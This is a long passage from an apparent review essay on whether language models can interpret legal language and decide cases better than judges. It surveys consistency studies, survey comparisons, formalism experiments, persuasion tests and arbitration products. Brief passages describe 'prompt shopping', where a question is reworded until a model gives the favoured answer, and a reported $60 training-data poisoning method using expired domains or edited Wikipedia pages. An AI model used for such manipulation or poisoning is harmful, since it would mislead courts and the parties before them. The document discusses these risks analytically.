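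Other researchers have found similar problems. Jonathan Choi used a model to write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract questions, and the answers varied considerably with the wording. Brandon Waldon, Kevin Tobia and colleagues reversed a model's answers by making small edits to the questions from *Snell* and *Deleon*. They were trying to make the model fail, but a lawyer defending a client would have the same motive. Critics including Waldon and colleagues, and Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen in *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025), worry about "prompt shopping", in which someone keeps changing the question until the model gives the answer they want.

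Newsom points out that lawyers already pick the dictionary that best suits their case. But there are only so many dictionaries, and the other side can check them all. A lawyer can word a question to a language model in any number of ways, try 50 of them in private, and show the court only the one that gets the most favourable answer. The other side can then find a wording that gets the opposite answer, which would at least show the judge that the model's answer is unstable, but not what the word means.

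### Comparing models with survey answers

A model could give the same answer every time and still misread a word, so Purushothama and colleagues tested both consistency and agreement with people in *Not ready for the bench*, first posted in October 2025. They took 138 short scenarios about insurance claims from an earlier survey of more than 1,300 American English speakers. About 30 people had judged whether the policy covered the loss in each scenario. The researchers put the same scenarios to 15 models, using nine wordings of the question.

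The models were very inconsistent when the question was reworded. They gave the same answer across all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Five of those nine came from GPT-4, a 2023 model that was the most consistent in the study. On the plain yes-or-no question, three models each gave the same answer in all 138 scenarios.

Some of this inconsistency matters less than it seems. In one wording, the model had to say whether it disagreed that John was not covered, which would confuse many people too. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous only a third of the time. The people surveyed did not see all nine wordings, so we can't tell how consistent they would have been.

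GPT-4 also agreed best with people. When the researchers asked the plain question, its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation between scenarios in how many people thought the policy applied. With the best possible cut-off for turning those probabilities into a yes or no, the model would have matched the majority 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Finding that cut-off required knowing the survey answers, so a judge might do worse.

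In one scenario, a sculptor called Belinda fills her upstairs bath with paint. The bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source, such as a burst pipe or faulty appliance". Only 17% of people favoured covering her, whereas GPT-4's output strongly supported it. The question was how people would understand "internal source". A bath is inside the house, but perhaps most people gave more weight to the fact that paint is not water.

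Purushothama and colleagues think an error in one case out of six defeats the tool's purpose. But surveys can be wrong too. Suppose 55% of all English speakers would say that a loss is covered. Nearly a quarter of random samples of 30 people would have a majority saying it isn't. No method could match the survey perfectly in such close cases. Sampling error doesn't account for GPT-4's answer in Belinda's case, though, because people largely agreed.

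The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Except for GPT-4, the models had little or no training beyond learning to predict text and follow instructions. The researchers chose them to test the claim that training on a huge amount of text is enough to make a model a good judge of ordinary meaning. The results count against that claim, but they provide little evidence about today's best commercial models.

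Scher (2026) used a court as the standard instead of a survey. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, disagreed with the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in four of eight cases. Eight cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and the disagreements don't show whether the model or the court was further from how ordinary people would read the words.

### Whether judges and dictionaries do better

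*Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025) compared how judges, lawyers and lay people read texts from American cases in which courts had relied on ordinary or plain meaning. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where the majority was clear. The courts, using dictionaries and canons (traditional rules for reading legal texts), predicted most people's reading about as well as the models did. This remained true when Martínez allowed for the possibility that a model already knew the case.

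A 2023 model and the courts matched ordinary readers' interpretations about equally well. That would meet a standard of equal performance, but not the outperformance requirement. It also weakens the argument that an error rate of one in six should rule out a model, unless the same rate should also rule out judges.

Dictionaries don't do especially well either. In a 2020 article, Tobia compared dictionaries, searches of large collections of text and the judgements of ordinary people, and found that the three gave different results. People's own sense of the language is also a flawed guide, because they tend to overestimate how many others share their reading of a contract. In experiments by Ward Farnsworth and colleagues (2010), people's policy preferences strongly affected whether they considered a statute ambiguous.

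Grimmelmann and colleagues accept that human interpretation varies in quality. But they argue that a judge's opinion has authority because it represents reasoning from the legal sources to a conclusion, whereas a model can produce an equally convincing opinion without that reasoning. This is a strong objection to letting a model write the judgment. It is weaker when a judge treats the model's answer as one piece of evidence, like a dictionary definition, which doesn't involve reasoning about the case either, because she still has to give her own reasons and a higher court can still correct her.

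### What newer models have changed

Most of these results come from models released between 2022 and 2024. In 2026 Dawson Petersen and two colleagues tested GPT-5, released in 2025, on questions adapted from the insurance survey, and collected new answers from people. Purushothama and colleagues report that when GPT-5 reasoned before answering, changes in wording affected it relatively little. But its answers still did not correlate well with people's. *Speaking of Language* (2026), an overview of research on how models handle questions about language, reports that the leading commercial models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones but still sometimes give implausible answers.

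So a model can become more consistent without becoming a much better guide to what ordinary people think. This may be because more reasoning makes a model read a policy more as a lawyer would. That would help a court that wanted the best legal argument, but not one that wanted to know what the policyholder would have understood.

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, answered their critics with a different kind of test. They took real contracts, hid a clause and asked readers to work out from the rest what it provided. One was an injured worker's agreement with his lawyers. In the invented dispute, he accepts a settlement the day after signing the agreement, without consulting the lawyers, and readers have to say whether he still owes their fee. The hidden clause required him to pay it. Because the parties had written the clause, Arbel and Hoffman knew the right answer without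 relying on a survey or a court.

Each question had four possible answers. Across three contracts, 465 members of the public chose correctly 55% of the time, and 48 lawyers and judges did so 59% of the time. Six models current in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, averaged 88%. Arbel and Hoffman shuffled the answers, so always choosing option A would not have helped. On 119 other contracts, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, the same models averaged 87%.

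This is much better evidence than the davinci-003 example, and the models clearly outperformed the participants. But reading a long contract for an online survey is tedious, and a judge who had heard both sides argue about it might do considerably better than those 48 lawyers and judges.

The models also relied heavily on what contracts usually say. When they saw only the contract's title and the dispute, they chose correctly 68% of the time. In the 119 contracts, they judged about 94% of the clauses that followed the usual legal or commercial rule correctly, but only about 60% of those that reversed it. The overall figure of 87% therefore depends on most of the clauses being ordinary. If half of the clauses in court were unusual, accuracy at the same rates would be about 77%. Parties may be more likely to end up in court over unusual clauses, though Arbel and Hoffman aren't sure.

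The models also often made the same mistakes. All six failed on the same five contracts, and on each contract at least four chose the same wrong answer. In a dispute about surplus bottles, none of the 84 runs that correctly found that the buyer must pay identified the correct price, a question on which people did much better. Agreement among several models gives a judge some evidence for their answer, but much less than agreement among several independent experts would.

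Arbel and Hoffman's test is also about what two parties agreed, not what a word means to the public, so it can't show whether a trampoline is landscaping. If the parties left something out because they could not agree on it, there is no agreed answer for a model to find.

*Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested how well 19 models assess constitutional arguments. They labelled fewer than 70% correctly, and logically irrelevant features heavily influenced their answers. The freely downloadable models that reason before answering did worse than some moderate-sized models that don't, so extra reasoning does not always help. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard that courts often apply. The models' answers tracked people's fairly well, but they were more uniform and appeared to favour governments and companies more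 than people's did.

A model that gives the same answer every time could mislead a court even if that answer matches the majority view. Suppose 60% of people think that pointing a gun at a cashier physically restrains her and 40% do not. A model that always answers yes would not show this disagreement. Under the rule of lenity, courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, so for the robber the disagreement could matter more than the majority view. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) reports a related weakness. The models it tested followed ordinary people's intuitions even where legal doctrine differs, but they often overstated or understated how strong those intuitions were.

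Far stronger models have been released since all the ones named here. They would probably be better at working out hidden clauses and less easily misled by changes in wording. They are less certain to agree more closely with ordinary readers, since GPT-5 was still weak at this despite being more consistent.

### What an answer is evidence of

Grimmelmann and colleagues call the instability of models' answers a reliability gap. They also describe an epistemic gap, the lack of a good reason to think the method measures meaning. To illustrate this second gap, they imagine a flawless survey that asks people who buy breakfast cereal how hot the sun's surface is. The survey would reliably measure what these people believe, but it would be a poor way to find out the temperature.

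Newsom thinks that models measure ordinary meaning because they learn from so much ordinary writing. Waldon and colleagues question the assumptions behind this, as do Pruss and Allen. When someone asks a model to define "landscaping", it probably imitates the definitions and discussions of language in its training text. It doesn't search that text and count how people have used the word. If so, its answer reflects what people say about words, which can differ from how they use them. Dictionary editors, by contrast, can at least say which examples they looked at.

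The insurance study provides some evidence against Newsom's argument. A version of Meta's Llama model trained only to predict text classified 80 of the 138 losses as covered. After further training to follow instructions, it classified none as covered. Both versions had learned English from the same enormous collection of writing, so the further training must have caused the difference. A judge who consults a commercial chatbot is using a model that has gone through several such stages of training, which the company chose for reasons unrelated to insurance law.

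Still, if a model's answers matched good surveys on hundreds of new questions, a judge would have a reason to trust its next answer, even if no one understood why the method worked. Grimmelmann and colleagues allow for this possibility. They compare generative interpretation with consumer surveys, which had to earn the acceptance they now have from courts in trademark cases. A court would need evidence about the same model, similar wording and a similar kind of question.

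The judge's own impression is a poor substitute for such evidence. Newsom was encouraged partly because ChatGPT's definition of landscaping matched what he already thought. But a judge who trusts an answer because he agrees with it has little chance of learning from it that he is wrong.

Where a lot of money is at stake, it may be simpler to run the poll that Roberts suggested. Arbel and Hoffman paid members of the public about $12 an hour. At that rate, polling 100 people for five minutes each would cost $100, plus the website's fees and the much larger cost of an expert to design the survey and defend it in court. The total would be trivial in a divorce worth millions, but not in a dispute over a $900 insurance claim, where a model might be the only affordable alternative to the judge's intuition. Neither method is much help if the court wants to know what the words of an old statute meant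 when it was passed, because readers from that time can't be polled and a model might give their usage too little weight.

### Choosing the model in advance

Arbel and Hoffman propose that the parties to a contract could prevent prompt shopping by naming a model in it, just as they now choose which state's law applies. Neither side could then look for a more favourable model after a dispute began. If the contract didn't name a model, each side would run its own query and disclose the model, its version and the exact question. The judge would weigh the results like any other evidence.

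Naming the model makes the result easier to repeat but doesn't make it more accurate, and the parties would still have to agree on how to word the question. The model may also become unavailable. OpenAI had withdrawn davinci-003 by the time Grimmelmann and colleagues tried to repeat the prenuptial example, and its successor gave the opposite answer. A couple could avoid this by naming a model that anyone can download and keeping a copy, though it might be 20 years out of date by the time of a divorce.

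Two companies with good lawyers could accept these risks knowingly, as they might accept an arbitrator they trust. Their consent would give the model's answer some authority even if it was not the best reading. An insurance customer is in a different position, because the insurer writes the policy and could test a dozen models on old claims before naming the one whose answers most often favour the insurer. The robber in *Deleon* never agreed to any model, so a court that used one to interpret the sentencing guidelines would have to justify its choice on other grounds.

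## Testing language models against judges on whole cases

Deciding what a word means is usually only one step in a case. A judge also has to work out which rule applies, how much weight to give earlier decisions, and what to do when a rule leads to an unfair result. Several researchers have given whole cases to language models and compared the models' decisions with those of human judges. Two of these studies repeat experiments that other scholars had run on US federal judges.

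### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave federal judges a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether a precedent (an earlier decision) supported the lower court's ruling. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention what the defendant was like.

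In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of the 31 judges. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had decided the same way, while the judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran reworded their instructions to try to make the model decide more like a judge, but this didn't work.

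GPT-4o looks like the better judge if we want judges to follow precedent and ignore sympathy. But Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, and a judge may reasonably give a weak precedent little weight, so GPT-4o's strong response to it could have been a mistake. The effect of sympathy on the judges is harder to defend. The researchers deliberately chose legally irrelevant details about the defendant, and nobody reading the judges' reasons would have known that these details affected their decisions.

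Posner and Saran point out that most people would not consider the students qualified to be judges. This doesn't show much by itself. Students may be unqualified because they have never run a trial or dealt with a lying witness, and still be better than judges at setting aside sympathy.

### A car accident and a choice of law

*Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) reports an experiment on 61 federal judges that has a clearer right answer. The judges had 50 minutes to decide a car accident case using realistic materials. Each had to imagine sitting in either Wyoming or South Dakota and choose whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the dispute. The accident had happened in one of those two states, and both parties lived in the other.

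Wyoming has a fixed rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann assumed that this was the state where both parties lived. So if two people from Nebraska crashed in Kansas, the correct answer was Kansas law for a judge in Wyoming and Nebraska law for a judge in South Dakota. They also varied which party was more sympathetic, which made eight versions of the case.

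Posner and Saran gave the case to newer models in a follow-up study, *Silicon Formalism*, and defined "correct" in the same way. The French site Developpez.com reports in *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* that GPT-5 chose the correct law every time in all eight versions. The table also includes scores for the judges and the other models from Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*.

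| Decision-maker | Legally correct decisions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges scored no better than chance, but they weren't necessarily guessing. Someone who always applied the law of the place of the accident would also score about 50%, by getting every Wyoming case right and every South Dakota case wrong. Many of the judges seem to have leaned this way. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) reports that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to decide by the older place-of-accident rule.

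Posner and Saran also warn against treating every departure from the law as a mistake. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, an online forum, they say that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it allows. That could excuse some of the South Dakota decisions, but not the departures in Wyoming, where the rule leaves no such discretion and Klerman and Spamann found that judges followed it only about 77% of the time.

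This is strong evidence that GPT-5 can apply a clear legal doctrine more reliably than judges working alone for 50 minutes, but weaker evidence about how it compares with courts. As one commenter on the forum objected, federal judges usually leave technical questions like this to their clerks, and many have not done such an analysis themselves for years. All eight versions also concern the same legal question, so we can't infer from a perfect score how GPT-5 would handle a different one. The original experiment was public well before GPT-5's release, so the model may have learned from discussions of it.

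### Whether departing from a rule is an error

Legal theorists call a judge who simply applies the rules a formalist. Legal realists think that judges also respond to fairness, consequences and their own experience, and some realists think they should. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner suggested that the models' formalism may be a weakness. Human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. He argued that models learn from the "official story" in published opinions, which present decisions as following from the law even when other factors decided them.

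Neither experiment gives much support to the idea that the judges departed from the law for good reasons. In the war crimes case, their decisions changed with how likeable the defendant was. In the accident case, they did not favour the more sympathetic party, though they showed signs of a slight bias towards the plaintiff. Judges can have good reasons unrelated to sympathy, but the experiments weren't designed to detect them.

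Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the conflict between rules and justice more directly. They ran six experiments with short invented cases and collected about 50,000 decisions from laypeople, legal professionals including judges, and three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). People tended to balance the legal rule against the justice of the particular case, but the models did not. When the researchers told the models to follow the law, considerations of justice had almost no influence on their decisions or reasoning. When told to do justice, the models decided as if the legal rules had ceased to matter. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed little. Asking a model to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made it somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

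Suppose a court must reject any appeal that arrives more than 30 days after the judgment. Two tenants facing eviction each file on day 31, one because she was in hospital and the other because he forgot. Many judges would want to hear her appeal and reject his. A model told to follow the law would probably reject both. A model told to do justice might ignore the deadline and decide each appeal only on whether the eviction was fair. Whoever writes the instruction therefore decides much of the case in advance.

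Rigid rule-following can still produce fewer mistakes than judges make, even if we agree that the woman in hospital deserves an exception. Suppose judges correctly tell good excuses from bad ones 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 late appeals, they will decide 200 wrongly. A model that rejects every late appeal makes one mistake for each person who had a good excuse. If 50 people had one, the model makes 50 mistakes and does much better than the judges, but if 400 did, it makes 400 mistakes and does much worse.

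Turning away someone with a good excuse may also be a worse mistake than hearing an appeal from someone who forgot. If it is three times as bad, judges are the better choice when more than about 77 of the 1,000 people have a good excuse, rather than 200. So to say whether a formalist model outperforms a judge, we need to know how often the rule gives the wrong result and how well judges notice when it does.

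The philosopher Tasioulas (2024) also says in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that letting judges depart from rules is not inherently "noisy". Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgements. For Tasioulas, whether departures are noisy depends on whether there are good reasons for them in particular cases and whether judges reliably respond to those reasons.

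Researchers could separate wise discretion from error by showing the two tenants' appeals to many judges. If 80% would hear the woman's appeal and 20% the man's, the judges are responding to a real difference between the tenants. If 50% would hear each appeal, the judges break the rule just as often overall, but the variation is noise. Katz seems to have a similar idea in mind on Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* page, which proposes measuring AI decisions by their sensitivity as well as their accuracy, consistency, bias and persuasiveness.

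### Consistent models that disagree with each other

Katz and Zamir also found far less variation in the models' decisions than in people's, which fits the uniform answers in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*. Consistency matters a great deal to the people whose cases a court decides. In the US asylum system, one judge admitted 5% of randomly allocated applicants and another admitted 88%, an example Tasioulas takes from Kahneman and his co-authors.

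If a government used one model for all these applications, the spread would largely disappear, but the model's decisions might fall at either end of it. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* shows how widely models can differ. Researchers asked five models whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes up and money can fully compensate the other side. Some economists of law think breaking it is then efficient, while others think the promise should still be kept. Across 158,388 decisions, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract 100% of the time in the basic version of the question, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

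A court that relied on one of these models would treat everyone's contracts the way that model does. Whoever bought the software would have chosen that approach, perhaps without realising there was a choice.

Human judges can also be more generous than the law requires. In further experiments that Katz describes, people sometimes gave up a contractual right, or shared a loss, when the other party was in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally correct. These experiments tested behaviour under contracts rather than judging, but a court that asked such a model whether a creditor had behaved reasonably might be told that strict enforcement was reasonable where few creditors would say so.

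### Tests of models from 2026

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. *JusticeAxis* (2026) tests newer models, and treats rigid rule-following and discretion without a legal basis as opposite mistakes. It compares each of a model's judgments with three prepared versions (one correct, one too rigid and one with too little legal basis) and records which is closest.

| Model | Closest to the correct judgment | Closest to the rigid one | Closest to the ungrounded one |
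|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with legal search | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% | 20% | 45% |

The weaker models mostly made the opposite mistake to formalism, reaching results the law didn't support. Letting Qwen search legal sources almost eliminated that problem but made the model slightly more rigid. Claude Sonnet 5's remaining mistakes also leaned towards rigidity by about three to one, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's were close to evenly divided. Formalism therefore seems to be common among capable models but avoidable.

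The models had most trouble with sentencing, which even Gemini got right only 74% of the time. Somebody had to decide what the correct judgments were, including how far a judge should bend a rule, so the scores measure agreement with those decisions. They don't show how well human judges would have done.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares models with judges on sentencing. Its researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, so they use the average of the judges' sentences as a benchmark. Every model tested was closer to that average than the judges were. They conclude that properly instructed models can sentence more accurately than judges, because anything that beats this minimal standard will be closer to any plausible correct sentence.

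That conclusion doesn't follow. In the earlier example, two judges give identical burglars four and eight months. If a model gives both burglars seven, it is one month from the average of six, while each judge is two months from it. But if the just sentence is four months, the model is wrong by three months each time and the judges by two on average. Staying close to the average guarantees an improvement only if the just sentence is also close to the average, or if the model matches the average exactly. If judges generally punish too harshly, as many theorists of punishment believe, a model could pass this test while making sentences worse.

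### Persuading a panel of experts

The legal scholar Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes a test that needs no answer key. He calls it the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. For judging, it would go roughly like this:

1. A program and, say, ten average human judges each write opinions deciding the same set of cases.
2. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who or what wrote them.
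3. The panel records which opinions persuade it that the result is right.
4. If the program persuades the panel at least as often as the average human does, it passes.

This standard requires equal performance, although Volokh would adjust the comparison to the job. A program for a supreme court would have to match the experienced appellate judges who are normally candidates for that court. He expects programs to start by drafting opinions for judges to review, and to be allowed to decide cases if judges nearly always adopt their drafts. A program could choose a result by writing an opinion for each possible outcome and picking the one it rates as most persuasive.

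Volokh prefers persuasion to correctness as a test because lawyers disagree about what is correct, and often think that more than one answer is defensible. An expert persuaded by an opinion has concluded that its result is right, by whatever standard she uses. Testing for persuasion therefore avoids the problem that made it hard to compare sentencing programs. Volokh doesn't use this test for how well a program establishes facts, because researchers can test that with cases where they know who was lying.

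*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) reports a version of this test, using models weaker than today's. People rated legal judgments by chatbots and human experts, and gave the chatbots higher ratings on several important qualities. Even Llama 2, an old and fairly weak model, scored higher than the humans on comprehensiveness and accuracy, and readers often mistook Claude 3's judgments for human work.

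A program might win by writing well. Suppose we knew the right results in 100 cases. The average judge reaches the right result in 80 of them and persuades the panel in 75. A program reaches the right result in only 70, but it is so good at making a weak case look strong that it persuades the panel in 85. The program would pass Volokh's test even though it decided ten more cases wrongly than the average judge.

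Volokh answers that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled persuaders. Some evidence supports him. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and experienced members and judges marked the papers. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. One comment was that the work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", as the examiners evidently did. A court would therefore need to pay its panel for enough time to check the arguments. It also couldn't save money by using a second model as the panel, because automatic grading differed greatly from the human examiners' grading.

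Grimmelmann and colleagues object that a model can write a convincing opinion without legal reasoning. That objection applies here too, because even a careful panel can't tell from an opinion how the program reached its result. But reading opinions doesn't verify a judge's reasoning either. The judges in the war crimes experiment wrote respectable opinions about precedent, while the defendant's personality apparently affected their decisions.

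The test would be better if the panel also read the strongest opinion for the opposite result, perhaps written by the same program. If half the panel read only an opinion for the landlord, the other half read only one for the tenant, and both halves were persuaded, we would learn that the program was a good advocate but not who should win. An opinion that still persuades readers who have seen a well-written rival is better evidence. It would also help to change a legally irrelevant detail, as Spamann and Klöhn did, and see whether the decision changes. These checks test more than rhetoric, and they still treat the program and the judges alike.

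A program could pass the test and still be unsafe. Volokh thinks the most serious practical problem is that litigants might hack it or exploit unexpected glitches. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* reports a panellist's warning, based on a paper by researchers at Google, that someone could plant false information in a model's training data for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains or editing obscure Wikipedia pages. A panel of retired judges would have no reason to notice this unless one of their test cases involved the false information.

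### What the rule of law asks of a judge

Volokh's motto is that we should evaluate the result and not the process. Tasioulas replies that the process can matter too. He starts from a modest idea of the rule of law, in which laws should be general, public, clear, stable and possible to obey, and officials should decide cases according to the announced laws. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller called this last requirement "congruence". Tasioulas sets aside democracy, equity and mercy because the case for AI judges is strongest if they only need to apply rules consistently.

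He distinguishes conforming to a rule from complying with it. A decision conforms if it is the one the rule requires. A judge complies if she takes the rule into account and it guides her to that decision. For Volokh, conforming is enough. If an AI judge's opinions consistently satisfy readers who expect decisions to follow the rules, what happens inside the machine makes no difference.

Tasioulas thinks the rule of law exists mainly to respect people's rational autonomy, their capacity to step back from their desires, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and decide accordingly. A shopkeeper uses this capacity when she reads the law before signing a lease, and a court that later ignores the law defeats her plans. Tasioulas asks whether a decision-maker must have the same capacity to respect it fully in others. He draws a comparison with choosing a spouse, which most of us want to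 do for ourselves even if a benevolent parent or a government data analyst would choose better.

The comparison doesn't help much, because the person who marries is deciding about her own life, whereas the shopkeeper doesn't decide her own case whether she appears before a judge or a program. If the program applies the law as published, the shopkeeper can plan as well as before, and arguably better if judges get the law wrong as often as those in the accident experiment. One could still object that someone who weighs reasons should answer to someone else who does. This is close to Susienka's argument about recognition respect, and it is just as hard to show how much accuracy we should give up for it.

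Complying could also matter in practice, because a program that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons may fail in a case unlike any in its tests. Nothing in it represents the purpose of the rule. A judge who understands why a filing deadline exists can work out what to do when a cyberattack closes the court's website for a week. Current models can produce good explanations of a deadline's purpose, so we should test whether they would fail here rather than assume it. Tasioulas's argument grew out of a 2021 lecture, when it was much easier to picture an AI judge as a machine that could only match patterns.

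He also worries that when AI judges become common, human skills may be lost, one style of legal reasoning may crowd out others, and citizens may feel the law no longer has a place for them. Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman predict in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* that AI will encourage a turn from "equitable" justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgement, to "codified" justice. If so, people may come to value uniformity more because AI courts provide it. A ministry that compared judges with programs twenty years from now might then find that programs do better partly because its idea of a good judgment had changed.

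Another objection to AI judges is philosophical and concerns understanding. The Cambridge article *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* offers what it calls a new argument against AI judges, and cites Brennan-Marquez and Henderson among those who share its starting intuition. The word "syntax" in its title recalls the philosopher John Searle's older argument that computers manipulate symbols by their form without understanding what they mean. Someone who accepts Searle's argument might say that an AI judge doesn't really apply the law, because it doesn't know what any law is about.

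Careful tests should be able to find any bad decisions that lack of understanding causes. If it doesn't affect any decision, the critic has to explain why a litigant should care about it. She might say that a judgment is a statement to the parties, which only someone who understands it can make. That would be a reason for a person to read and adopt the judgment, but not obviously a reason for a person to work out the answer.

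### Courts and arbitrators in 2026

In courts, AI still mostly supports judges. Posner cited surveys in which a majority of American federal judges said they used AI tools. In *Judges On AI*, Alan Albright, a federal judge in Texas, describes uses such as organising material before a hearing or while drafting an opinion, and thinks this could leave judges more time for the issues the parties dispute. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more ambitious practice, "simulated judgments", in which a model helps write the opinion while the judge keeps final control and responsibility.

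The pressure to go further is strongest where courts can't keep up. Tasioulas cites backlogs of about 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Brazil's National Council of Justice set up a working group to regulate generative AI in the country's courts, and one of its members, the federal judge Isabela Ferrari, has co-written a paper on the subject (Ferrari, Narang and Chien 2025). A litigant who would otherwise wait ten years might accept a less accurate automated judge, just as a patient with no dermatologist might accept a less accurate app.

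Courts also need somewhere to test models before relying on them. Daniel Ho and Olivia Martin argue in *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026) that the AI tools judges can choose from are unsatisfactory, and that the judiciary should run its own secure system for testing the most advanced models. They mention an experiment by the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky, who gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued in the US Supreme Court and asked it the justices' actual questions. The model sometimes missed the point of a question, but he concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average advocate before the Court. Judges could use the judiciary's system to replay old cases in the same way, but with the model deciding the case instead of arguing it.

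Private arbitration, in which the parties agree to let someone other than a court settle their dispute, is further along. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI arbitrator under Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that it would make mistakes, as judges do, but would not have more cases than it had time for. Posner thinks AI could first become established in private dispute resolution, because it promises to be faster and much cheaper.

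In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) make larger claims for a rival commercial system, Arbitrus. They say it automates the whole arbitration process, already performs as well as human arbitrators, and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They are selling the product, and the claim that it performs as well as humans raises the same questions about who decides what a good decision is.

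Even so, two companies might sensibly choose it without settling those questions. When they sign a contract, neither knows which of them will benefit from an arbitrator's mistakes. If the mistakes favour neither side, the expected gains and losses cancel out, while the $90,000 saving is certain. In a $1 million dispute, that saving is 9% of the amount at stake, which could justify a few more errors. The argument is weaker for disputes between a large company and its customers, because only the company sees enough cases to learn which arguments succeed. In criminal cases the errors don't cancel out, because a defendant who serves an extra year gains nothing from another defendant's early release.

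## Human review and the right to a human decision

Judges who use AI usually still make the final decision, and many governments want something similar for other automated decisions. The usual compromise is to let the system decide but allow a person to check the result and overturn it. This seems to preserve the system's speed while partly answering the dehumanisation objection. Whether it succeeds depends on what the person affected can insist on and whether reviewers can tell good decisions from bad ones.

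### Deciding, reviewing and contesting

A model refused the benefit claim of the man with epilepsy without any information about his dog. A right to a human decision would let him insist that an official decide the claim from the start. With a right to human review, the model could refuse the claim first, but an official would then have to look at it and could reverse the refusal. A right to contest would let him dispute the refusal and require the agency to respond to what he says about the dog. The agency could do this without involving an official, for instance by having a language model reassess the claim using his letter.

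*The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, divides the proposals slightly differently. Some would let people contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, some would let them opt out of AI decisions in advance, and some would ban machines from certain decisions. An opt-out and a ban both put a human in charge from the start, but a ban also applies to people who would prefer a machine. France passed an early ban in 1978 that prohibited courts from basing any judgment of a person's conduct on an automated profile.

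The paper lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed some version of the right. Together, all the endorsing governments have jurisdiction over most of the world's population. Many of these endorsements are in ethics guidelines, which people generally can't enforce in court. A 2022 White House document, for example, said that people should be able to opt out of automated systems "where appropriate".

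Binding rules vary more. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reports that Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibit solely automated decisions by default, much as the EU does. Bahrain, Brazil and Uganda allow them, with certain protections for the people affected. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's ruling is likely to have a high impact. The United States has no general rule, but its constitution guarantees a jury in criminal trials. Since a judge may not take the jury's place, a program probably may not either.

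### Article 22

The best-known version of the right is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, the person has a right to human review rather than to a human decision, and the organisation must let them obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

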